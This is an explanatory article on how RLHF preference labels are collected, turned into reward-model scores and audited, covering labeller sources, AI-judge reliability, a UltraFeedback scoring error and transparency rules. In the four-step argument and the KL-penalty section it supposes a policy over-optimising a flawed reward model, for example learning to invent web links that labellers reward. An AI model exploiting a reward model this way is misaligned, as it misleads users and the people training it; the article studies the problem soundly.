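# Reward models trained on preference labels that cannot be checked

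## From a comparison of two answers to a trained model

A reward model is a computer model that gives a numerical score to an answer written by a language model. Companies that build chat assistants use these scores in training. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model itself learns from records of choices in which a person or another AI model picked one of two answers to the same question. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to summarising text. By 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic were using it to make language models follow instructions.

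A *preference label* records which of two answers to the same prompt (the text a user types) a *labeller*, human or machine, chose. A *preference dataset* is a collection of prompts, answer pairs and labels. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compares four public datasets and lists what every such dataset contains at a minimum: a prompt, two answers and a mark on the preferred one. These don't show who chose, under what instructions, or whether the same person would choose the same way next week.

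### From a prompt to a choice

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models. The company hired about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test. The contractors wrote good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The resulting model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings. Finally, it trained the language model to score well with the reward model on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, using the reward model's score in place of the contractors' judgment of the new answers.

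Ranking produces many labels at once. A contractor saw between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 labels and nine give 36. But all 36 labels come from one person at one sitting, so a careless ranking makes many of them wrong. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a related problem when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept the pairs from each prompt together in one training step.

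In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at every turn. The worker picked the more helpful and honest reply, and the conversation continued from it. In a second task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply. Someone who saw those choices without the instructions would take the more harmful reply for the better one every time. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so the training data does not distinguish strong preferences from modest ones.

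### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out a single number instead of a prediction of the next word. Given a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it returns a score $r(x,y)$. The labels contain no scores, only choices, so something has to connect the two. Nearly everybody uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

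$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a one-half chance of being preferred. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the chances, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, it minimises the average of this loss over the dataset:

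$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model already scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13 and training changes little. The loss rises to 2.13 when the chosen answer is two points behind, and the correction is strong. Training always moves the model towards the label, because the procedure includes no check on whether the label or the model was wrong.

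Suppose that 100 labellers compare the same two answers and 70 choose A. For a score gap $d$ in favour of A, the average loss is $-0.7\log\sigma(d) - 0.3\log\sigma(-d)$. This is smallest when $\sigma(d)$ equals 0.7, which gives

$$d = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

If 70 of 100 people choose answer A over answer B, A leads by about 147 points on the chess Elo scale, using the conversion in Bai and colleagues. The lead is the same whether the other 30 really preferred B or everybody preferred A but had a 30% chance of choosing B by mistake.

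Real datasets usually have one label per pair rather than 100. With a single label for A, the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows, but having to fit thousands of other pairs with the same network limits the gap. The score for any one answer therefore comes from pooling labels across pairs that the network treats as similar. Pooling makes the method work because isolated mistakes tend to average out, but it also means that a mistake many labellers share can affect the scores of answers none of them saw.

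Bai and colleagues tested how well the scores predict choices, using comparisons they had kept out of training. Scores from a reward model trained only on helpfulness labels matched the workers' choices closely. When the gap between two answers' scores implied a 70% chance that workers would prefer the higher-scoring one, they preferred it about 70% of the time. A model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together was slightly under-confident. This is a good result, but the test measures only how well a model predicts crowdworkers' choices, so a reward model could pass it perfectly while repeating every mistake the crowdworkers make.

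### From scores to a policy

The *policy* is the language model that the developer trains to produce high-scoring answers. If training pursued the score and nothing else, the policy could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

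Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The first term is the expected score of the policy's answers. The second is the *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving away from the answers the starting model would give. It averages, over the policy's answers, the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes each answer than the starting model does. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit over-optimisation, which is training past the point where a higher score still means a better answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the reward model is accurate only for answers like those in its training data, and that without the penalty the policy can also collapse into a few high-scoring replies.

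The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, the formula with $\beta = 1$ gives a best policy that writes A 70% of the time, matching the 70 out of 100 labellers who preferred it. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gap of 0.85 becomes 8.5 in the exponent, and the best policy writes A about 4,800 times for every B. Training in practice stops short of this optimum but moves toward it. A weak penalty for moving away from the starting model therefore turns a modest majority into near-certainty, whether or not the gap came from a labelling error.

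Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the formula so that the policy's own probabilities replace the score. It then trains the policy on the preference labels with the Bradley-Terry loss and no separate reward model. Best-of-n selection draws n answers from an unchanged policy, scores each with a reward model trained on the labels, and keeps the highest-scoring one.

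### Who makes the labels

Preference labels come from paid people, from AI models and from users who vote on the answers they get.

Paid crowdworkers produced the Anthropic labels, known as HH-RLHF. Early in the project, roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues vetted the workers by reading samples of their conversations, on the theory that people who write well also judge well, and did not filter them by how often they agreed with anyone else. By contrast, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, who talked with 21 models about subjects of their own choosing. The participants scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and a pseudonymous ID links each score to a profile of the person who gave it. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people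 to rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness. PluriHarms contains no answer pairs, so it is not strictly a preference dataset, but it shows how 100 people judge the same item.

AI labellers are much cheaper. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 prompts, had four models answer each, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to score the answers from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with written reasons. They had GPT-4 score all four answers in one pass because they worried that its standards would shift between runs. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for training chat models, adapts the same method with a later model, GPT-4o. The answer with the highest average rating becomes the chosen one, and the rejected one is picked at random from the lower-rated answers. The label comes from these averages rather than from GPT-4o choosing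 between the two answers, and a lead of a quarter of a point counts as much as a lead of four points.

Users supply votes on LMArena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and then picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both answers as bad. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted 240,000 votes in the site's first months, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports over 3 million a year later. The site uses the votes to rank models, again with the Bradley-Terry formula, and Shen and colleagues trained reward models on a release of them. Only a vote that picks a winner yields a preference label. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on models that did not change over the period and found that 17% were "both are bad". Their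 data came from a public log that identifies voters by a scrambled form of their network address and omits the prompts and answers. LMArena (2025) has separately released 140,000 conversations from the spring and summer of that year.

| Dataset | Labeller | Size | Same item labelled more than once? | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | About 162,000 comparisons | No, except about 320 that Anthropic researchers also labelled | Bai and colleagues |
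| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 340,025 pairs from 255,864 answers | No, though each answer also has a separate overall score | Cui and colleagues |
| Tulu 3 | GPT-4o | 354,192 pairs | No, one set of ratings per answer | *Tulu 3* |
| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants | 68,371 scored answers | No, people scored answers in their own conversations | Kirk and colleagues |
| PluriHarms | 100 paid participants | 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts | Yes, 100 people rated each prompt | Li and colleagues |
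| LMArena | Users of the site | 1.8 million votes in the public log | Almost never | Chen and colleagues |

The LMArena row needs a qualification because people hardly ever vote twice on the same two answers, even though the same two models may be compared thousands of times. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a reworking of the 2025 release, notes that prompts almost never recur across pairs. A 70-to-30 result therefore summarises votes on 100 different questions from up to 100 different people, rather than 100 opinions about the same pair of answers.

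### Where preference labels still matter

Developers no longer rely on preference labels for everything. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and in programming, it can run the tests, so the reward comes from the check instead of a preference label. Tulu 3 already had a separate training stage that used such checks. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on these training methods, Nathan Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer. His example is two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two leading models. No test suite can determine which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder.

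Such judgments are still in demand. Lambert reports that in 2026 the company behind LMArena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million, within about eight months of starting to sell preference tests to businesses. ChatGPT has also shown users pairs of answers from different test versions and recorded which they chose.

Some pairs of answers can be checked. If a prompt asks for an answer in lowercase letters, a few lines of code can check which answer complied, and a label produced this way is as reliable as the code. But developers have less need for a labeller's opinion where such a check exists. The move to automatic checking has therefore made preference labels a smaller part of training and probably a harder part to verify, since the remaining labels are for cases with nothing to check against.

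Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of the pipeline. Contracts with labelling firms often restrict release of the data, and companies normally keep their instructions to labellers private. Shen and colleagues similarly complain that technical reports on new models stress the quality of their preference data but give almost no details about it.

### The argument in four steps

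The case for worrying about labels that nobody can check runs as follows:

1. Preference labels contain errors, and nobody can say which labels are wrong.
2. The reward model learns the errors along with everything else.
3. Optimisation enlarges them, because the policy moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly.
4. Later checks may miss the result, because they often depend on similar labellers or similar scores.

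In an example of the first step, Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links, even when the links did not work. Anthropic had told the workers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to favour links, a policy trained on its scores could start to invent them, and new workers who were equally hurried could approve of the invented links. Bai and colleagues did not trace the effect of the dead links through these later steps, which remain conjecture here.

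The chain can also stop at any step. A program that opens every link would catch the invented ones in seconds. A strong KL penalty might keep the policy close to a starting model that rarely invents links. And if labellers' mistakes are random rather than systematic, most of them may cancel out when the reward model learns from many labels, which would leave little error for optimisation to amplify.

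## What can be checked about a label and what cannot

A program can open a web link and find out whether it works. It can't find out who preferred the answer that contained the link, whether that person would choose it again, or whether users want links at all. People who talk about "label quality" often run these matters together, but each needs its own evidence:

- *Provenance*: who or what made the label, when, under which instructions and with which tools?
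- *Reproducibility*: would the same procedure give the same label again?
- *Correctness*: does the label agree with a stated standard, such as "choose the answer with the right final number"?
- *Validity*: does the label measure the preference or quality it is supposed to measure?

A label is *unverifiable* on one of these points if the person checking it can't test that point with the records and tools they have. An employer may be able to look up which account made a choice, while a researcher who downloads the finished dataset usually can't. If the employer deletes its logs, nobody can look it up any more, but the choice itself hasn't changed, so an unverifiable label may still be correct.

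A label can be correct only relative to a standard, such as the instructions given to the labeler. "Choose the answer written in lowercase" determines the correct label in nearly every case, but "Choose the more helpful answer" does so in far fewer, and two careful people can both follow it and choose differently. When instructions leave that much to the labeler's judgment, there is often no fact about whether a label is correct, and it is more useful to ask what the label measures.

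### A good answer on one point leaves the others open

An AI labeller can leave a complete record of the model, the prompt and the date, but the record doesn't guarantee that a second run would give the same label. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) examines AI judges, which are models used to compare or grade answers, in this case program code. It notes that their verdicts can vary even when the grading rules and the prompt stay fixed. One reason is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

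A 70% repeat rate understates how often a judge gives its usual verdict. If runs are independent, a judge that gives its usual verdict 82% of the time will match itself in about 70% of pairs of runs, because 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70. A changed verdict also doesn't prove a mistake. A labeller who picks A on Monday and B on Thursday may be accurately reporting that they have almost no preference.

Labels can also be consistent but wrong. Norman and colleagues tested 21 AI judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. They measured self-agreement by running the same comparisons three to five times at temperature 0, with stored replies turned off so that every run produced a new verdict. They measured position bias by showing each pair in both orders and calculating how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half, so a judge that ignored the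 order would score 0.

Of the sixteen judges tested for both self-agreement and position bias, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B had the highest self-agreement (0.992, where 1 is perfect) and also the strongest position bias (0.192). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for self-agreement and 0.125 for position bias. A judge that always chose the first answer would have perfect self-agreement, but its labels would record only the order in which the answers appeared.

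None of the other 14 judges combined self-agreement above 0.95 with position bias above 0.10, so this failure is worth checking for but is not typical of AI judges. Someone who checked only self-agreement would still have ranked Qwen 3 8B first. Repeatable labels can be wrong even when the labelling procedure involves no chance. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, built labels that anyone can recompute exactly from stored judgments about each prompt and answer, but they warn that those judgments may be mistaken.

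A correct label may still not measure what its users care about. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rates each answer for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. Suppose one answer to a medical question gets 2 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else, and a second answer gets 4 on all four. The averages are 4.25 and 4, so a label for the first answer is correct under the rule "highest average wins", but a patient would probably want the second. *Helpful or Safe?* raises a similar objection to the versions of UltraFeedback that reduce the four ratings to one verdict. When helpfulness and safety conflict, a single verdict has to favour one of them, and the label doesn't show that anyone made that choice.

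Norman and colleagues' results also show that agreeing with people's preferences is different from being able to recognise a right answer. Two of their test sets are MT-Bench, which has comparisons decided by human experts, and JudgeBench, which has 350 items labelled for objective correctness. On the MT-Bench comparisons that had a winner, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched the experts 84.8% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 84.1%. On JudgeBench, the models scored 95.6% and 66.4%. Someone choosing a labeller by its agreement with expert preferences would have seen almost no difference between them.

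### Four labels

The table applies the four questions to four kinds of label.

| Label | Provenance | Reproducibility | Correctness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between a right and a wrong mathematics answer | Not needed to check the choice | Not needed either | Anyone can check it | Good for right answers, doubtful for good explanations |
| An anonymous contractor's choice of the more helpful answer | At best known to the employer | Testable only if the employer can find the contractor again | Partly testable against the instructions | Open |
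| A choice by a closed AI model, since withdrawn | Can be complete | Lost | Other labellers can review the stored answers | Open |
| A user's thumbs-up | At best known to the company | Hardly testable | No stated standard | A real user's reaction, but to what? |

Labels on mathematics questions are the easiest to check. If a prompt asks how many prime numbers are below 30, and one answer gives 10 and the other 11, a label preferring the first is correct no matter who made it or how. Even a random choice could have produced it, so one correct label is weak evidence about the labeller, who may have picked the longer answer and been lucky.

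Counting the primes below 30 can confirm a label that prefers an answer of 10 to an answer of 9, but it can't confirm a preference between two answers that both give 10. One might list the primes while the other explains how to find them, and a label that prefers the explanation reflects a judgment about teaching. Two labels in the same mathematics dataset can therefore differ greatly in what anyone can verify about them.

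The contractor's choice is closer to ordinary practice. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, describes such work using leaked instruction guides and conversations with someone who works on the prompts. Hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT prompts. For each prompt, they summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique a set of answers. According to one guide, an excellent answer shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help, and has a clear, natural and "appropriately warm" style.

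The employer could test whether such a rating is reproducible by giving the same contractor the same answers a month later without announcing the repeat. An outsider with an anonymous dataset can't do this. A different contractor could rate the answers, but that would measure whether two people agree, and two people can disagree even when each of them rates consistently.

Parts of the guide provide a standard. A reviewer can check whether an answer is accurate and can probably tell whether it addresses the request, but whether it is "appropriately warm" is much more a matter of taste. The contractor's written summary can help a reviewer tell a misreading from a difference in taste. If the user wanted help ending a friendship and the contractor thought the request was about repairing one, even a careful rating is based on the wrong request.

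The user could best judge whether a label is right, but the contractor has only the user's words, sometimes with a short summary of earlier chats. The contractor may also have had no preference before the task required one, which is another problem for validity.

A dataset that relies on a company's model can become impossible to reproduce even if its provenance is well documented. Suppose the dataset names the model, includes the full prompt and settings, and stores the reasons the model wrote for each choice. If the company then withdraws the model without having released its weights (the numbers that define it), nobody outside the company can run the procedure again.

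Norman and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of five weeks and point out that companies update the models they host, sometimes silently. A dataset that gives only a model's public name may therefore leave its users unsure which version made the labels, even long before the company withdraws the model.

A newer model can label the same pairs, but then the labeller has changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) studies this change, and its judges include four successive releases of one model, MiniMax-M2. Two models with similar overall accuracy can still label many pairs differently. In Norman and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its successor GPT-4.1 matched the MT-Bench experts 83.2% and 83.0% of the time. If the two models never erred on the same comparison, they would disagree with each other on about a third of all comparisons.

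GPT-4.1 scored 75.1% on JudgeBench and GPT-4o scored 66.7%, so a successor's disagreement with an old label can be a useful hint that the label is wrong. It can't show whether the old model would have made the same choice twice. If the dataset stored the answers, people can still judge them, so withdrawing the old model makes it much less difficult to check whether a label is correct than to check whether it can be reproduced. A labelling model with public weights avoids most of the problem if somebody keeps a copy and records the settings.

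A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so a developer must add a losing answer to turn it into a preference label. The developer might choose an answer that another user disliked or one that nobody rated, and each method assumes something about what the thumbs-up meant.

The thumbs-up has an advantage over the contractor's rating because it comes from the person who had the question, who knows whether the recipe was for tonight or the bug was in production. But the user may have approved of the facts, the tone, the speed or the end of a long conversation. The test is also nearly impossible to repeat, because nobody gave the user a standard to apply and the moment has passed. The thumbs-up may be a valid label for a company that wants to know whether users leave satisfied, but it is much less valid as a label of whether the advice was true.

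### Who made the human labels

A provenance record can be false as well as missing. A dataset may list a label as human when the human asked a chatbot which answer was better. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that labelling firms had dismissed contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI to do the work. Those projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that 404 Media obtained.

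Cox interviewed three people who did work for OpenAI. All three said that the rules forbid reviewers from using AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs over it. One of the three admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said that dismissals happen "all the time".

Some contractors review other contractors' work, partly to catch AI use. An internal document tells them not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector because these tools "are not reliable". It tells them to look at the overall pattern of someone's work and not to reveal what made them suspicious. They watch for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and people who finish very quickly.

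Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI systems. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. Those tools could include software that records how long a task took or whether someone pasted in text, so Mercor's reliance on them doesn't necessarily contradict the advice against detectors.

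This is good evidence that the problem exists and that employers act on it, but it can't show how common the problem is. Three people who agreed to speak to a journalist are not a random sample, and "all the time" is not a measured rate. Counting dismissals wouldn't give us the rate either. If 100 of 10,000 contractors lost their jobs for using AI, perhaps 1% had used it and reviewers caught them all, or perhaps 20% had used it and reviewers caught one in twenty. Some of the 100 might not have used AI at all, and were suspected only because they write quickly and use dashes.

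Concern about this is older than the OpenAI projects. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that between 33% and 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had used a language model when asked to summarise research abstracts. They relied on keystroke records and a program trained to recognise AI-written text. That was a writing task from the early months of ChatGPT, so the percentages are not an estimate for contractors today.

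Preference labels are especially hard to check. A program can analyse the sentences in a summary, and a website can record the keystrokes used to write it, but a choice between two answers may consist of one click. If a contractor reads both answers, asks a chatbot on another device and clicks on the answer the chatbot chose, the label contains no trace of this, though reviewers can examine written critiques such as those in Project Lily, and an unusually long or short delay may look odd.

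How much harm this does depends on what the labels are for. The judges in Norman and colleagues' tests matched human experts on roughly 79% to 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons that had a winner, so a copied choice would often match a careful person's, and it might even be better than a tired contractor's. But a developer that pays for human labels usually wants information that its models can't supply. If it uses those labels to check an AI labeller, and some of them came from a similar AI, the check will overstate how well the AI labeller agrees with people.

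A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies that the article doesn't name, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or purposely picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, given the hundreds of other people who were also rating answers. That doubt has some merit, but purposely picking the worst answer does more harm than choosing at random, which still selects a clearly better answer half the time. Anyone with access to the labelling process can corrupt labels on purpose, and a careful saboteur can make each one look like an honest difference of opinion.

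### How a scoring error in UltraFeedback came to light

AI labels have a practical advantage over labels that contractors record with a click, because a model can give its reasons at little extra cost and these can be stored in the dataset. Stored reasons helped Argilla, which makes software for reviewing training data, find a serious fault in UltraFeedback.

Argilla's staff sorted the chosen answers by overall score, read some of those at the top, and found that many didn't deserve to rank so high. They then compared each score with GPT-4's written critique and found answers with a highly negative critique but a score of 10, the highest possible. After a short investigation, they had identified hundreds of such cases and reported the fault to UltraFeedback's maintainers. The same mismatch had passed into the training data for Zephyr, a chat model from the AI company Hugging Face, so Argilla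 told Zephyr's team too.

Argilla narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, at most about 3% of UltraFeedback's roughly 64,000 prompts. These errors were worse than 2,000 random mistakes would have been, because they consistently favored bad answers. A bad answer with a score of 10 scores at least as high as any other, so it tends to become the chosen answer in its pair. While work on the original dataset continued, Argilla made new labels from the four separate ratings and trained its own model, Notus, on them.

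People could find these errors without running GPT-4 again because the dataset was public and contained several records of the same judgment (a critique, an overall score and the separate ratings), two of which contradicted each other. If UltraFeedback had included only the labels "chosen" and "rejected", the same errors would have been there, but outsiders would have had no other record to compare them with.

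A label can be wrong even when the labeller is known and the procedure is published. An AI judge replies in ordinary text, and a program has to extract the verdict and store it, which can introduce an error after the judge has finished. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* therefore counts this step as part of a judge's reliability. Its measures include whether the program could read a verdict from the reply and what it did when it could not.

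Comparing records reveals only contradictions between them. If GPT-4 failed to detect a false statement in an answer, it could praise the answer in its critique, rate it highly for truthfulness and give it a 10. These records would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't run such a comparison on the preference data behind the best-known chat models, because companies keep most of it private. Two instruments give some idea of what the companies could disclose and what the law requires.

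*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scorecard published that December, rated 13 AI companies on how much they reveal, using 100 indicators. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and a middle group that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 36. Part of the fall in the average may be due to changes in the index, which revised many indicators and added companies that earlier editions had not scored. Training data was among the subjects companies revealed least about.

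Those scores describe the particular models listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. All three have newer successors. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted reports about themselves. The index team compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, from information it gathered itself.

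The second instrument is the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of the summary, which covers every stage of training, including the one that uses preference labels. The two instruments treat the three main sources of labels as follows.

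| Who made the labels | What earns credit in the Transparency Index | What the EU template requires |
|---|---|---|
| Paid people | Naming the five largest sources of new human-generated data, the instructions, and the workers' pay, location and protections | A narrative description |
| AI models | Naming the five largest sources of synthetic data and its main purpose | The model's name if it is on the market, otherwise information about the model |
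| Users | Naming the five largest sources of usage data and explaining how users learn of this use | A yes or no on whether user interactions went into training, and a general description of the services that supplied the data |

Neither instrument deals specifically with preference labels. A company could earn the index's points for human-generated data by describing the people who write model answers, without mentioning those who compare them. A high total score is even weaker evidence of disclosure about preference labels, since it also depends on things like water use and protection for whistleblowers. The index does give points for disclosing the instructions to workers, which would help a great deal with preference labels. Without those instructions, an outsider can't judge whether a label is correct by the developer's own standard.

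The EU template is more explicit about AI labellers. Its section on synthetic data mentions AI feedback through reinforcement learning, so a company that has a commercial model judge its answers should name that model. The section doesn't require the company to disclose the prompt, the temperature or the date of the labelling. An outsider who knows only the model's name could guess at some likely biases but could not repeat the labelling.

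Human labels come under "other sources of data", together with material such as digitised paper documents. The template mentions datasets that people label on commission and human data for reinforcement learning, but it sets no minimum for the description, so a sentence saying that the company hired contractors to compare answers might be enough. The user-data section requires even less detail, and a single "yes" could cover both a thumbs-up and the text of millions of prompts.

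The template has these gaps because the European Commission designed it mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and chose a level of detail that would protect trade secrets. Companies don't have to reveal the exact mix of their data. Under the notice of July 2025, the duty to publish applied from that August, but companies had two more years for models already on the market. Enforcement was to begin in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

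The items missing from the table matter more for judging label quality than the ones in it. Neither instrument has an item on how often two labellers agreed, whether anybody repeated a sample of the labels, or whether the labellers could use AI tools. A company could publish all of this without naming any workers. It could also give each labeller a pseudonymous number, as the PRISM dataset does, so that outsiders could see whether a few people had made most of the choices. Such a record would still depend on what the company knows about its workforce. If a contractor copied choices from a chatbot and nobody noticed, the company would report them as human data.

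## Whether the labeller had a preference to report

Even if an employer knows who made a label and is certain that no chatbot helped, the label records a preference only if the contractor had one. A contractor who has to choose between two polite replies to "Hello" will click on one, whether or not they care which reply the user gets.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that this happens often, especially with questions about values. Their argument has five steps:

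1. Training on preference labels assumes that people have preferences between answers, that the labelling task captures them, and that combining many labels gives the right result when people disagree.
2. Sixty years of research on surveys and decisions show that people readily answer questions on which they have no settled view.
3. Judging whether an answer is harmful, neutral or appropriate resembles those questions.
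4. Labellers with settled preferences would respond in nearly the same way if an item came back, even in different words. In two datasets many did not, and the inconsistent ones leaned in one direction.
5. Researchers should therefore find out whether labels record preferences before they look for better ways to combine them.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't want developers to abandon RLHF, and they accept that labels are probably sound when one answer is clearly better. The survey research behind their argument is well established. How far it applies to preference labels depends mostly on what they found in the two datasets.

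### Answers without opinions

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many respondents might as well have answered at random. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change a lot when "I don't know" is an option.

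The psychologist Paul Slovic made a less extreme claim in 1995, that people often have no ready-made ranking to consult and so build a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that people may choose one gamble over another and yet put a higher price on the one they turned down. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people choose differently when an outcome is described as a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. A *constructed preference* contains some information about what the person found important at that moment, but it may change if the question is reworded.

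Ghafouri and colleagues put these ideas into a scheme with four kinds of response.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Suitable test | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a task that demands an answer | Show the same item again later | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot | Change the wording but not the meaning | Ask a better question and interpret with caution |
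| Measurement artifact | A misread answer, a misused scale or a habit such as picking the first option | Swap the order, and look for high ratings of obvious failures | Fix the task or screen the labellers |
| Genuine preference | Values or tastes, perhaps not fully settled | All of the above, plus agreement with the person's answers to related questions | Train on it |

These tests measure consistency, so they can't detect a labeller who consistently answers a different question. If one labeller always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "comforting", both would pass, though they would often disagree.

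People with settled values can also fail the tests, because someone who likes two answers equally may pick a different one each time.

### The same answer with different scores

PRISM's website stored each participant's slider score as a number from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical items that the same person had scored. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by 15 points or more, which they counted as inconsistent.

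In 44 of the 136 pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model were all exactly the same. (In 70 of the others the answers differed at least slightly, so the person may have had a reason to score one higher.) The gaps in the 44 pairs ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. The researchers read each case and classified it themselves:

- They called 25 non-attitudes. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100.
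- They called 14 constructed preferences. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another.
- They called four measurement artifacts. In one, a model had merely repeated the user's question, and the same person gave this 47 and 1.
- They called one a genuine preference that had not fully settled. It concerned an AI that agreed with a political statement, and the scores were 63 and 85.

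The researchers picked the 44 pairs because the scores differed, and they acknowledge that this prevents any estimate of how common non-attitudes are. The 57% figure therefore can't be applied to all labels, or even to unstable labels in general. The "Hello" exchange probably accounts for three of the 25, since three scores make three pairs.

Kirk and colleagues, who created PRISM, had already examined a fairer sample. They collected cases from the opening turns of conversations in which one person had scored identical answers, whether or not the scores differed. They also found 44 cases, but different ones, and in most of them two related models happened to give the same reply. The median gap between the scores was 1 point, the mean was 5.8, and three quarters of the gaps were no larger than 6.25. One participant said "hello", got the same greeting from three models and scored them 97, 93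 and 97. When different people scored the same answer to the same prompt, the highest and lowest scores were on average 35 points apart. If people had moved the slider at random, each person's scores would not have been so much closer to each other than to other people's scores.

Most of these duplicates appeared on the screen together, so an attentive participant could have matched the sliders. The duplicates show that people can use the slider precisely, but they are little evidence of whether someone would give the same score a month later.

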